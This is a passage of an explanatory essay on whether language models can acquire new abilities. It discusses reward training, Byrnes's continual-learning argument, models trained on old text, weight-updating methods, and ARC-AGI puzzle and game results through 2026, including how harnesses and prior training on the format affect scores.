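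In one study, researchers invented symbolic systems with their own rules for combining two elements. They used reinforcement learning to train models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. The success rate on a chain closely tracked the product of the success rates on its steps. Training also made the models worse at some problems, because it maximises the average reward, which can rise even if performance on a few problems falls.

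Choosing which steps to combine is a further skill. In the game Countdown, players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C, and all longer versions of it, from the reward training. The base model could write such expressions but almost never used them for the right puzzles. After training on the remaining puzzles, it used them for the right ones. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reward training produced new combinations when the model already had the component skills. When the model had only memorised examples of the combined task, reward training just made existing solutions more frequent.

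These results count against Chollet's claim that networks cannot combine stored programs into new ones, at least when training can change the weights. They don't show that a model can combine programs this way while working on a task.

Tasks that involve gathering information might leave more room for new combinations. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to use a search tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it had to find the director's name and then search for that person. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model 81. The team calls this a genuine expansion, but the trained model solved only five questions that the base model had missed, and it missed one that the base model had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split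 at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without the tool, both models solved 84.

### What a rare success shows

A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. With unlimited attempts, a base model would eventually write any proof or program that fits within its length limit, but so would a machine that picked tokens at random. If producing a solution once in unlimited attempts counted as having an ability, reward training could never add a new ability.

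The same standard would imply that AlphaZero learned nothing. Before training, its network favoured no particular chess move, so every brilliant game was already possible. With about 30 legal moves per turn, the probability of a given sequence of 40 moves was roughly 1 in 10⁵⁹. Training only made good moves more likely, yet people generally agree that AlphaZero learned to play.

The number of attempts therefore matters. Yue and colleagues used at most about a thousand, which is few enough for their result to be informative. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts must already have most of what the solution requires. If training raises that rate to nine in ten, it has made the ability reliable, but there is little reason to think the model has acquired a new concept.

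But reliability is valuable in itself. A base model that writes one correct solution among 999 wrong ones is useful only to someone who can pick out the right one. A program can do this for mathematics problems with known answers, but there may be no such program for a business plan or a medical diagnosis, and without one a rare success is almost worthless. Training that makes success common builds the checker's judgement into the weights, so the model can use it without help.

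Reward training mostly makes existing abilities reliable, but under favourable conditions it also builds combinations that the base model almost never produced. In the clearest cases, people created these conditions by supplying graded rewards, worked examples or a suitable order of tasks.

### Byrnes's argument about frozen imitators

Once training ends, a model can learn only from its input. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that this rules out an important kind of learning, continual learning. His standard examples are AlphaZero, a person building up expertise over 20 years, and the deep Q-network, a 2013 DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. Each has one rule for choosing actions and another that permanently changes its parameters. Each can learn new ways of seeing a problem without experts to copy, and can build on what it learned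 earlier.

His argument uses the Atari program.

1. A deep Q-network starts with random weights and gets better at the game Breakout over a million steps.
2. A transformer trains on the record of those steps, learning to predict the network's next move. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.
3. To imitate the network fully, it would have to go on improving past anything in the record, as the network itself would.
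4. The network improves by changing its weights millions of times. The transformer's weights can't change, so its activations would have to reproduce the effect of all those updates.
5. Byrnes considers this practically impossible for a transformer. The only realistic way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to run them, with code that changes real weights.

An ideal predictor such as Solomonoff induction could do it, because the programs it considers include the deep Q-network. A transformer can perform only calculations that fit in its layers. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, as in the regression where one layer performed the equivalent of one step of gradient descent. At that rate, 100 layers could perform about 100 steps.

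Byrnes makes the same point using Anthropic head Dario Amodei's description of future AI as a country of geniuses in a datacentre. If the geniuses were people sealed in for the equivalent of a century, Byrnes argues, they would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy. He does not believe that language models with very long inputs could do this. He concedes that they might match what the people would do in the first minute, because people need longer than that to form new concepts.

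### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes also proposes an experiment in which developers train a language model on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. Linear algebra is the mathematics of matrices, which are grids of numbers that transform lists of numbers. The developers would then put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's input and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

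This is difficult because the concepts build on one another. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the pair (1, 1) into (3, 3). The direction stays the same and the length triples, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix, with eigenvalue 3. A reader who can't multiply a matrix by a pair of numbers can't follow that explanation, and later chapters use eigenvectors to explain further ideas. A student spends weeks on each set of concepts until it becomes familiar. The model's weights don't change from one token to the next, so Byrnes thinks it must make sense of all the concepts from scratch for every token, within one pass through its layers.

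One commenter replied that a model can write things down. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem implies that the number of layers then no longer limits the model's serial depth, the number of operations it can perform one after another. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million operations in sequence.

The commenter added that stored context can act like updated weights. A model keeps intermediate results for every token it reads and can use them when processing later tokens. If it has written a good explanation of matrices, the stored results for that passage may represent the concept well enough for later passes to use it directly. Rewards could train a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to look for another explanation when one doesn't help.

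Byrnes answered that notes are more text, and that textbooks already contain the best explanations people could write, so a model that can't use them won't be helped by its own notes. He compared this to a woman who learns linear algebra and sends her notes back in time to her earlier self, who would still need weeks of study. He conceded that a model could in principle simulate any computer by writing out steps, but said that this would not be understanding.

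The reply is right about serial depth taken by itself, since writing does remove that limit. No theorem settles the remaining claim, which is about how much new material a model can take in during one pass. A good definition reduces the work, because someone who has been told that a matrix triples the vector (1, 1) can use that fact without repeating the multiplication. But each written token carries far less information than the activations that produced it. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning and claimed only that further training might fix it.

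Another commenter pointed out that models already navigate unfamiliar software during tasks that take a person eight hours. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks by recombining what they knew, without learning anything new. That may be right, but he could say the same about almost any success. The linear algebra experiment is a better test because it specifies in advance what the model has not seen.

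Byrnes says his argument does not show that language models are unintelligent or that they can't reach superintelligence. He expects someone to invent true continual learning eventually, and thinks it will be an algorithm that changes weights.

### Attempts to imitate a learner

In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind tried something close to the Atari example, which they called algorithm distillation. They recorded reinforcement learning programs improving at many small tasks, such as finding a hidden goal in a dark room, and trained a transformer to predict the next action from a long stretch of that history. The transformer then improved at unseen versions of the tasks with its weights frozen, and did so faster than the programs it had imitated.

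Byrnes objects that the new tasks were too similar to the old ones. In the dark room, for instance, a network could do well by searching until it received a reward and then returning to the same place, which is a useful strategy but far from a general way to learn.

A commenter offered a later study as a counterexample, citing a graph where the imitator scored higher than its teacher. Byrnes noticed that the graph showed only the teacher's early attempts, while the imitator had probably trained on later and better ones, and the commenter accepted this. Byrnes suggested a fairer test: cut off the teacher's record while the teacher is still playing badly, and see whether the imitator goes on to discover what the teacher would have discovered. Another commenter reported a very small success of this sort. A network trained on 50-step records of a program choosing among slot machines with unknown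 payouts kept learning until step 100.

### Models trained on old text

Some researchers now train models only on text from before a chosen date, which gives an approximate version of Byrnes's experiment. A modern model cannot be used instead because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns, telling it to behave as if it lived in the past does not reliably remove its knowledge of what came later.

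*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights pairs of rival theories and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's relativity did with Hendrik Lorentz's equations. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers replaced them to disguise the subject. Relativity was the exception, probably because its formula is recognisable under any names. The test covered only five cases, but it suggests that the model was mostly remembering the history.

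The best-documented model of this kind is talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Programming languages did not exist in 1930, so the team showed models trained on this text a few functions in Python and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few problems, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the input contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

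Models of the same design that were trained on the modern web, which contains a lot of code, did far better. The old-text models improved slowly as they got larger. This fits Byrnes's view that models work best with concepts from their training. But talkie is a weak test of his prediction about the best current models. It is small, and scanning errors damaged much of its training text. It received a few examples instead of a textbook, and its later training focused on conversation rather than long reasoning. Its training text also included old scientific journals, so it does not exclude linear algebra, which dates from the nineteenth century.

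Another problem is that text from after the cutoff date can leak into the training data. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations because the filter missed modern introductions and misdated documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests its models for leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff date reveals a leak. The models also assigned lower probability to descriptions of later events, as models trained only on earlier text should.

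Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a modest attempt at something similar. Its developers trained a model on text from before 1900, then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that contradict the physics of the time, such as the photoelectric effect. The model scored 0.58 on their physics test. Even if it had scored perfectly, people would have done much of the discovery, because they knew which observations mattered and built the reward around them.

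A decisive experiment would use two copies of a large reasoning model trained without linear algebra. The first copy would get linear algebra textbooks as input and could write unlimited notes. The second would be trained on the same textbooks. If the second copy did much better on new problems, Byrnes would be right that stored context can't replace learning in the weights.

### Changing the weights in use

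Developers could also let the weights change while a model is in use. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys skill at an old one. A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn further tasks. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that large pretrained models suffer much less from both problems than the small networks of earlier research, since developers could not otherwise train a model in several very different stages. It argues that these models are weaker at cumulative learning, in which earlier knowledge speeds up later learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, whereas language models learn new fields less efficiently than their enormous amount of training would suggest.

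Several recent methods try to connect what a model reads with what its weights store. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, released in February 2026, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the main weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, the addition can consist of one grid of 4,000 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,000, for a total of 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network that reads a document and produces the addition without a separate training run. This second network is almost literally a fitted B, since it takes in data and returns a changed function. Byrnes does not count it as true continual learning. Storing a document in the weights is also easier than building a new field on top of it.

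Titans, a design from Google Research, contains a memory module that changes its own weights as it processes text, and changes them more when the material is more surprising. A successor called Hope has several such parts that change at different speeds. In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in their input. A standard model lost most of its ability to translate Manchu after Kalamang was added, while a version of Hope with parts that change at three speeds kept nearly all of it. The largest Titans model had only 760 million weights, so it is unclear how well the approach works in much larger models.

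In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues combine fast changes to a model's instructions with slow changes to its weights. The method revises the instructions using written feedback, so that they include details of the current task, and trains the weights using rewards. It needed as little as a third of the examples that reward training alone required, and it moved the model less far from its starting point. When the tasks kept changing, the combined method learned each new one, while reward training alone stalled.

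No method yet handles every part of learning after pretraining. A recent benchmark turned familiar language-model tests into sequences that introduce new subjects and change old facts. Methods that rewrite the instructions adapted quickly to each stage but did worse on later ones. Distillation retained knowledge well but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reward training handled changed facts best, but noisy rewards disrupted it. Compressing the context reduced computation but didn't make new tasks much easier to learn.

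### Whether an added training loop counts

If a model improves because a program collects its experiences and retrains it on them every night, the frozen function is only part of the system that learns. Byrnes would say the learning then comes from the code that runs gradient descent, not from anything the model acquired by imitating people. That distinction matters for his claim, which is about what a frozen model can do, but it matters less for whether fitting functions can yield general intelligence, because the nightly program is also fitting a function.

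Like a harness, a training loop can count as part of a general mechanism if it stays the same for every task. What people do inside the loop matters more than who wrote it. Someone has to decide which experiences are worth learning from, and something has to judge whether the result is better. Tiwari and colleagues' method needs tasks with rewards and feedback, and Doc-to-LoRA needs a document worth storing. One commenter on Byrnes's argument suggested treating successive versions of ChatGPT as a single learner, since each version benefits from users' reactions to the last. That learner would include the company's staff, because they choose most of what it learns from.

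Byrnes doubts that language models could run such a loop alone, inventing useful concepts and training them into their own weights. A reader objected that a recent system had made progress in mathematics in roughly this way. Byrnes replied that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. A system that uses Lean depends less on human help than one that uses a reward built for a single task, because people wrote Lean once and it can check proofs in almost any branch of mathematics. But Lean only checks whether a proof is valid. Without people, the system would also have to assess whether a new definition is worth having.

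## Tests on puzzles and games the model has not seen

The easiest way to judge whether a finished model can learn something new is to test it on tasks that neither the model nor its developers have seen. The longest-running test of this kind is ARC-AGI, which Chollet introduced in 2019 alongside his measure of intelligence. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now maintains it and runs yearly contests. AI systems took about five years to do well on the first version, but only about six months on the third.

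### Coloured grids

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a task consists of a few pairs of small coloured grids and one unpaired grid. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the unpaired grid. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a task typically has two to six pairs, and the grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. The tasks rely on basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, so specialist knowledge is little help.

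In the small example below, each digit stands for a colour, 0 is an empty cell and a slash marks the end of a row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 020 / 000 / 005 | 000 / 000 / 025 |
| Pair 2 | 300 / 000 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 300 |
| Test | 400 / 700 / 006 | ? |

The coloured cells seem to move to the bottom row. But in the test grid, the 4 and the 7 are in the same column and can't both end up there. Someone who pictures them as solid blocks will leave the 4 resting on the 7 and answer 000 / 400 / 706. The next task will have a different rule, such as completing a pattern or deleting everything except the largest shape. Each task therefore needs a new function, as each invented temperature scale did, but the solver no longer knows that the function will be as simple as a straight line.

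ARC Prize publishes some tasks for practice and hides the rest. Contest entries run without internet access on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entrants see their scores on one hidden set of tasks while they work, and a second hidden set decides the final ranking. Testing a company's own model is less secure because ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the company's servers, so it uses a separate "semi-private" set for these tests.

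ARC Prize also checks that people can do the tasks. When it announced the second version, ARC-AGI-2, it said that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts (ARC Prize, 2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, adds that they needed no prior training.

### Adapting to each puzzle

Language models that answered straight away did badly on the first version. ARC Prize reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored 5% in 2024. If larger models trained on more text had been steadily acquiring a general way to learn from examples, their scores should have risen more than this.

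Systems that adapted to each puzzle did much better. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. Much of the progress came from test-time training, which changes a model's weights for one puzzle at a time.

1. The system hides the output of one pair and treats the remaining pairs as examples. Three pairs yield three small practice tasks.
2. It rotates and reflects each practice task, which gives eight versions, and swaps the colours around. With ten colour schemes, there are now 240 practice tasks.
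3. It trains the model briefly on these tasks, often by adjusting a small addition to the weights.
4. The model answers the real question in several rotated and recoloured forms. The system turns the answers back and chooses the most common one.
5. It discards the changes and starts again on the next puzzle.

Here gradient descent fits a new function to three examples, which would normally be far too few. It works because the model already has useful biases from earlier training and because people chose sensible ways to generate more examples from those three. Rotating every grid in the falling-blocks puzzle makes the blocks fall sideways, but the pairs still follow a consistent rule. The method's designers knew this about ARC puzzles and used it to create the extra examples.

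Reasoning models adapt without changing their weights. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% when ARC Prize tested it in December 2024, and 87.5% with much more computation. The model wrote out long chains of reasoning in which it could try a rule and switch to another if the first didn't fit.

Scores fell again on the second version, released in March 2025. Models that answered without extended reasoning scored 0%, and the reasoning systems then available to the public scored only a few percent. ARC Prize said its puzzles revealed missing capabilities that do not "spontaneously emerge from 'scaling up'".

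In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) singled out the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly proposes an answer, checks it and revises it. On a grid puzzle, a language model might write a short program for the rule, run it on the example pairs and look at the cells that came out wrong. Suppose its first program for the falling blocks moves everything down one row. In both pairs a block has to fall two rows, so the program fails and the model rewrites it. But a program that moves every block straight to the bottom row would pass both examples and still fail the test. The loop can only eliminate rules that contradict the examples, so the model still has to choose well among the rules that remain.

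By the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 by reasoning alone, and a refinement system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%. The best contest entry scored 24%, but it cost only $0.20 per task because the rules limited spending. The limit was $50 for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

A year later, AI systems had nearly solved the second version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. ARC Prize announced the results of its final ARC-AGI-2 contest on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target. Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna won with 91.25%. According to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access. No company's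 servers had handled the final hidden tasks, so nobody could have trained the system on them.

### Practice on the format

A model can learn the style of ARC puzzles even when the test tasks are kept secret, because thousands of people have published ARC puzzles, solutions and commentary that can end up in its training data.

*ARC Prize 2025* describes evidence that this has happened. ARC's files store each colour as an arbitrary digit, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The testers gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without mentioning colours or ARC, but its reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. The model is very unlikely to have guessed this, so its training data almost certainly included ARC material.

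*ARC Prize 2025* calls the result knowledge-dependent overfitting. The model may have seen enough puzzles to learn what kinds of rule their authors like, even if it has not memorised any hidden answers. That would help it with new puzzles by the same authors and much less with other problems. Under Chollet's measure, this familiarity would count as prior knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* also concludes that reasoning systems in general work well where training has covered the necessary knowledge and the task offers a way to check answers.

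Small models can do well on ARC if they are trained specifically for it. Researchers at Cognizant trained a transformer with 75 million weights only on ARC data. They designed it to preserve the two-dimensional layout of the grids, and they made extra training examples by transforming the existing ones. The model solved about 76% of the public test tasks from the first version of ARC. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours in total on one graphics processor. It can't hold a conversation or write a program. It scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so its training carried over poorly to harder puzzles in the same format.

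The Cognizant model scored as well on ARC-AGI-1 as the o3 preview did at its lower setting, although on a different set of tasks. A high score on those puzzles therefore doesn't require broad ability. It is better evidence of broad ability when it comes from a model built for other purposes and not also trained for the test.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. Its tasks are small turn-based video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few actions, such as pressing a numbered button or clicking on a cell, but isn't told what the actions do or how to win. In one game, the player rotates a container and pours paint to copy a picture. In another, the way forward depends on combinations of keys. Each game has several levels, and later ones add complications.

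The game format removes some of the help that people gave in earlier versions. A grid puzzle comes with examples that someone chose to reveal the rule, but a player of these games has to gather evidence by experimenting and also work out the goal. There are 25 public games for practice, and the others stay hidden.

The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. The Decoder explained the calculation at the launch. If a person finishes a level in h actions and the AI system needs a larger number a, the system's score for that level is

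(h / a)².

When a person takes 10 actions, the scores are as follows.

| Actions by the AI system | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

Squaring the ratio penalises systems that succeed by trying everything. But an average score is hard to interpret on its own. If all levels counted equally, 25% could mean that a system finished every level using twice as many actions as people did, or that it matched people on a quarter of the levels and failed the rest.

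The human standard also differs between accounts. The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten players, while ARC Prize's later analysis used the median of the players who completed each level, an easier standard to beat.

When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%. To find out why, ARC Prize analysed the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 160 games. The models often worked out what a single action did but not how the game worked. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified the button that rotated the container by its fourth move and the button that poured the paint by its sixth, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring.

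The models also confused new games with old ones. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gives the example of GPT-5.5, which guessed that the game of key combinations might be Breakout, with a paddle, a ball and bricks, and spent its moves on that theory. The models likened other games to Tetris, Pong or Sokoban. These errors resemble ChatGPT's mistake about steel and feathers, because the model responded to a more familiar problem than the one it was given. In the spring of 2026, results on these games favoured the view that language models mostly retrieve stored functions.

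### From under 1% to nearly 100%

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next model, 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, predicted that if the trend continued, models would score near the maximum by the end of the year. The prediction was nearly right, but whether it came true depends on how testers connect the model to the game.

A harness must pass each new screen to the model and return the model's action to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness does little else. The model can write notes for later steps, but the harness discards the rest of its reasoning after every action. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with two features that it offers to all its programming customers. One keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises older material instead of cutting it off. With both features,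 the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%.

OpenAI argued that every test measures a technical set-up as well as a model. In reply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were available to every customer and had not been developed for the test, but acknowledged that different settings make companies harder to compare.

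ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's September model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's context management. The table lists these results in sequence and gives December's scores as Faisal reports them.

| Model | Standard harness | With its provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
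| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra also learned from less experience than people did. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. With the context features on, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The squared score was meant to expose systems that solved games by exhaustive experiment, which Astra evidently did not do.

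It was much less cost-efficient. The best run cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Most of that paid for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. Chollet's measure counts experience and prior knowledge, but not energy or computation, so these costs don't lower a system's intelligence by his definition, though they do affect how widely people could use it.

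### The notation and programs Astra wrote

The records of Astra's games show that, between the first screen and the solution, it wrote itself notes in a shorthand it made up for the game. In one game with extending arms, a plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is a sequence of changes to the parts coloured 8 and 10. Another note listed the screen position of the control for each operation. In a different game, Astra used one short line to record the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

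ARC Prize had seen such notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise and compact. In July, Claude Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections.

In a separate trial, ARC Prize gave Astra a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In one game, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program that found routes through the maze. It later wrote a second that covered the combat rules and a third that predicted how patrols would move. A fourth compared these predictions with what happened on the screen.

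Although Astra was a fitted function with frozen weights, it wrote the maze program after the game began, from its experience of that game. This comes closer to a procedure B that returns a function f than anything in the regression experiments. Anyone could read the program, and it is a model in Darwiche's sense because it represents how the guards and walls behave and can predict the effect of a move that nobody has tried.

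The individual techniques were not new. Programmers have written route finders for decades, and Astra's training surely included many of them. But Astra had to work out for itself that the coloured cells formed a maze, find out how the guards moved and combine the techniques into a working solution. Astra reasons, keeps notes and runs code as it plays, so Chollet's exemption for test-time adaptation applies to it. The result shows that this exemption is broad, though, since a language model in a fairly simple loop did the adapting.

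ARC Prize points out that PRO-LONG gave Astra help that the human players didn't have. The humans had neither programming tools nor a scratch pad. The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from the other two harnesses, so they did not depend on these programs.

### How much the harness contributed

The same model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other, so one could argue that the software around the model supplied the missing intelligence. ARC Prize's results at different reasoning-effort settings help assess this argument.

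| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, although the lowest reasoning setting did worse than no extended reasoning. With context management, which keeps the model's earlier work, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. A likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game from its notes at every move, and more reasoning partly makes up for the loss. On the games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with context management.

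A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would also play badly, and nobody would say that ordinary memory was doing the person's thinking. The context features contain no information about mazes or paint, and they stay the same for every game and every other use of the model. They therefore count as part of a general mechanism, like any other fixed harness.

Memory can't explain most of the progress either. GPT-5.6 Sol had both features and scored 38.3%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without them. In the standard harness, the best score rose from below 1% in March to 81.2% in December, and the model still chose its own notes.

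Harnesses that people design for particular games are different. The Decoder reported an example ARC Prize gave at the launch, in which a model using a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The designers had in effect solved the first game themselves, as Evans had solved his geometric puzzles in the 1960s. A test with only the familiar game would have made the system look nearly perfect.

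Many later harnesses fall somewhere in between. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several systems with scores of 99% or 100% on the 25 public games, when the best model in the standard harness had 30.2%. One system made a language model write a working simulation of each game and check it before planning any moves. Another rejected any proposed rule that failed to reproduce what had already happened in the game. Both methods follow general scientific advice and contain no solution to any game, but people supplied them after seeing the games. The public games were also open to everyone, so the scores don't establish how the systems would do on hidden ones.

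The 2026 contest tested such systems on hidden games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the Fields Model entry came second, 1.4 points behind. According to ARC Prize's account of its first milestone prize, a small open model that wrote and ran Python programs won an earlier stage. A good score therefore doesn't require a frontier model, but the contest systems were built specifically for these games, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability.

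### How much preparation contributed

Training for the format is harder to rule out. Developers of the later models knew what ARC-AGI-3 looked like. They could have written hundreds of similar games, rewarded models for exploring them well, and trained on records of good play without seeing any of the hidden games.

Claude Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 gives some grounds for suspicion, because its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically level with two other leading models. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

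The model stated the rules before its first move, when the game had not yet provided any evidence, which suggests that it recognised a type of puzzle from training. Ning considers the pattern consistent with training on data from the same genre, but Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's score to stronger logical reasoning. Both may be right, since practice on puzzle games could improve reasoning about them.

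GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to explain this way, though the explanation remains possible. A model that had only learned a catalogue of common mechanics should do well on games that use them and badly on others. Astra solved nearly all the games, including hidden ones whose designers were trying to be original. But all the games came from one organisation and share a format, and whenever ARC Prize tests a company's model, the semi-private games pass through that company's servers. A set like Witness, made by someone else in another style, would test Astra better than more ARC-AGI-3 games.

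Even if developers trained Astra on many similar games, that wouldn't mean it was only retrieving stored answers. With enough variety, it could have learned a procedure for the whole family of games, as the networks in the regression experiments did for a family of functions. Using that procedure on a new game would be real learning, but the training people arranged would determine which games it worked on, and a new family might require new training.

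Astra's exploration, notation and plans all come from its fitted weights. Developers didn't write the procedure it uses to explore a game. They trained the network until it wrote useful reasoning, and the main thing they added by hand was a loop that feeds the network's own text back to it. Reward training for reasoning could still raise a different objection, that the ability comes from a procedure people added to the fitted function and not from the function itself. This objection has some merit, because models that answered immediately did very poorly on the first two versions.

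The results suggest that GPT-6 Astra builds a new function for each new game. It took too few actions to have been searching blindly, and its notes and programs show the function developing. The results don't establish how much of this depended on practice with similar games, or whether Astra would learn as efficiently in a format it hadn't been prepared for.

### What Chollet and ARC Prize expected

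Chollet's main expectation, that models relying only on their weights would fail at unfamiliar puzzles, held up well on the first two versions. For at least five years, making models larger was not enough to solve the puzzles, and GPT-4o still scored 5%. The large gains began when systems started to train, reason or revise their answers during the task.

His organisation, ARC Prize, made the broader claim that scaling alone will not produce general intelligence. The scores support this if "scaling" means only pretraining larger models on more text. Their support is less clear if the term includes reward training, which also fits a function and which companies have expanded enormously. No one had to replace neural networks or gradient descent to beat these tests. The claim would be impossible to refute if ARC Prize counted every successful method as a new idea beyond scaling.

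ARC Prize made a more precise prediction about action efficiency, which turned out to be wrong. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, its researchers expected that an AI system might solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person. After Astra's results, they published the failed prediction together with what they found, which was that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

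ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra a general intelligence. Its definition requires a system to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove this. The games are small, have fixed rules and no element of chance, and each has a definite goal. Much of ordinary life and work has none of these features. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should succeed in the standard harness, where the best score so far is 81.2%.

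These reasons are fair, and ARC Prize gave at least some of them beforehand. The games also end too soon to test the kind of learning Byrnes had in mind. Astra can build on its notes for hundreds of moves, but its weights don't change during a game, and the test doesn't require it to spend months building one difficult concept on another.

A weakness of ARC Prize's position is that ARC Prize can always produce another test. In 2025 it defined the remaining gap to general intelligence as the set of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and said the gap would be closed when nobody could find any more. This standard can be met in principle, but it depends on how hard people look, and it may take a long time to be clear that they have stopped finding such tasks.

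The next version may also depart from that definition. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and to aim it at an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Most people rarely invent anything new. If ordinary players can't do the tasks, a model's failure will no longer reveal a gap between AI and people in general, only between AI and unusually creative people. If they can, the designers will have to show that the tasks require invention rather than the kind of recombination that Astra has already managed.

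## Evidence from mathematics, research and ordinary work

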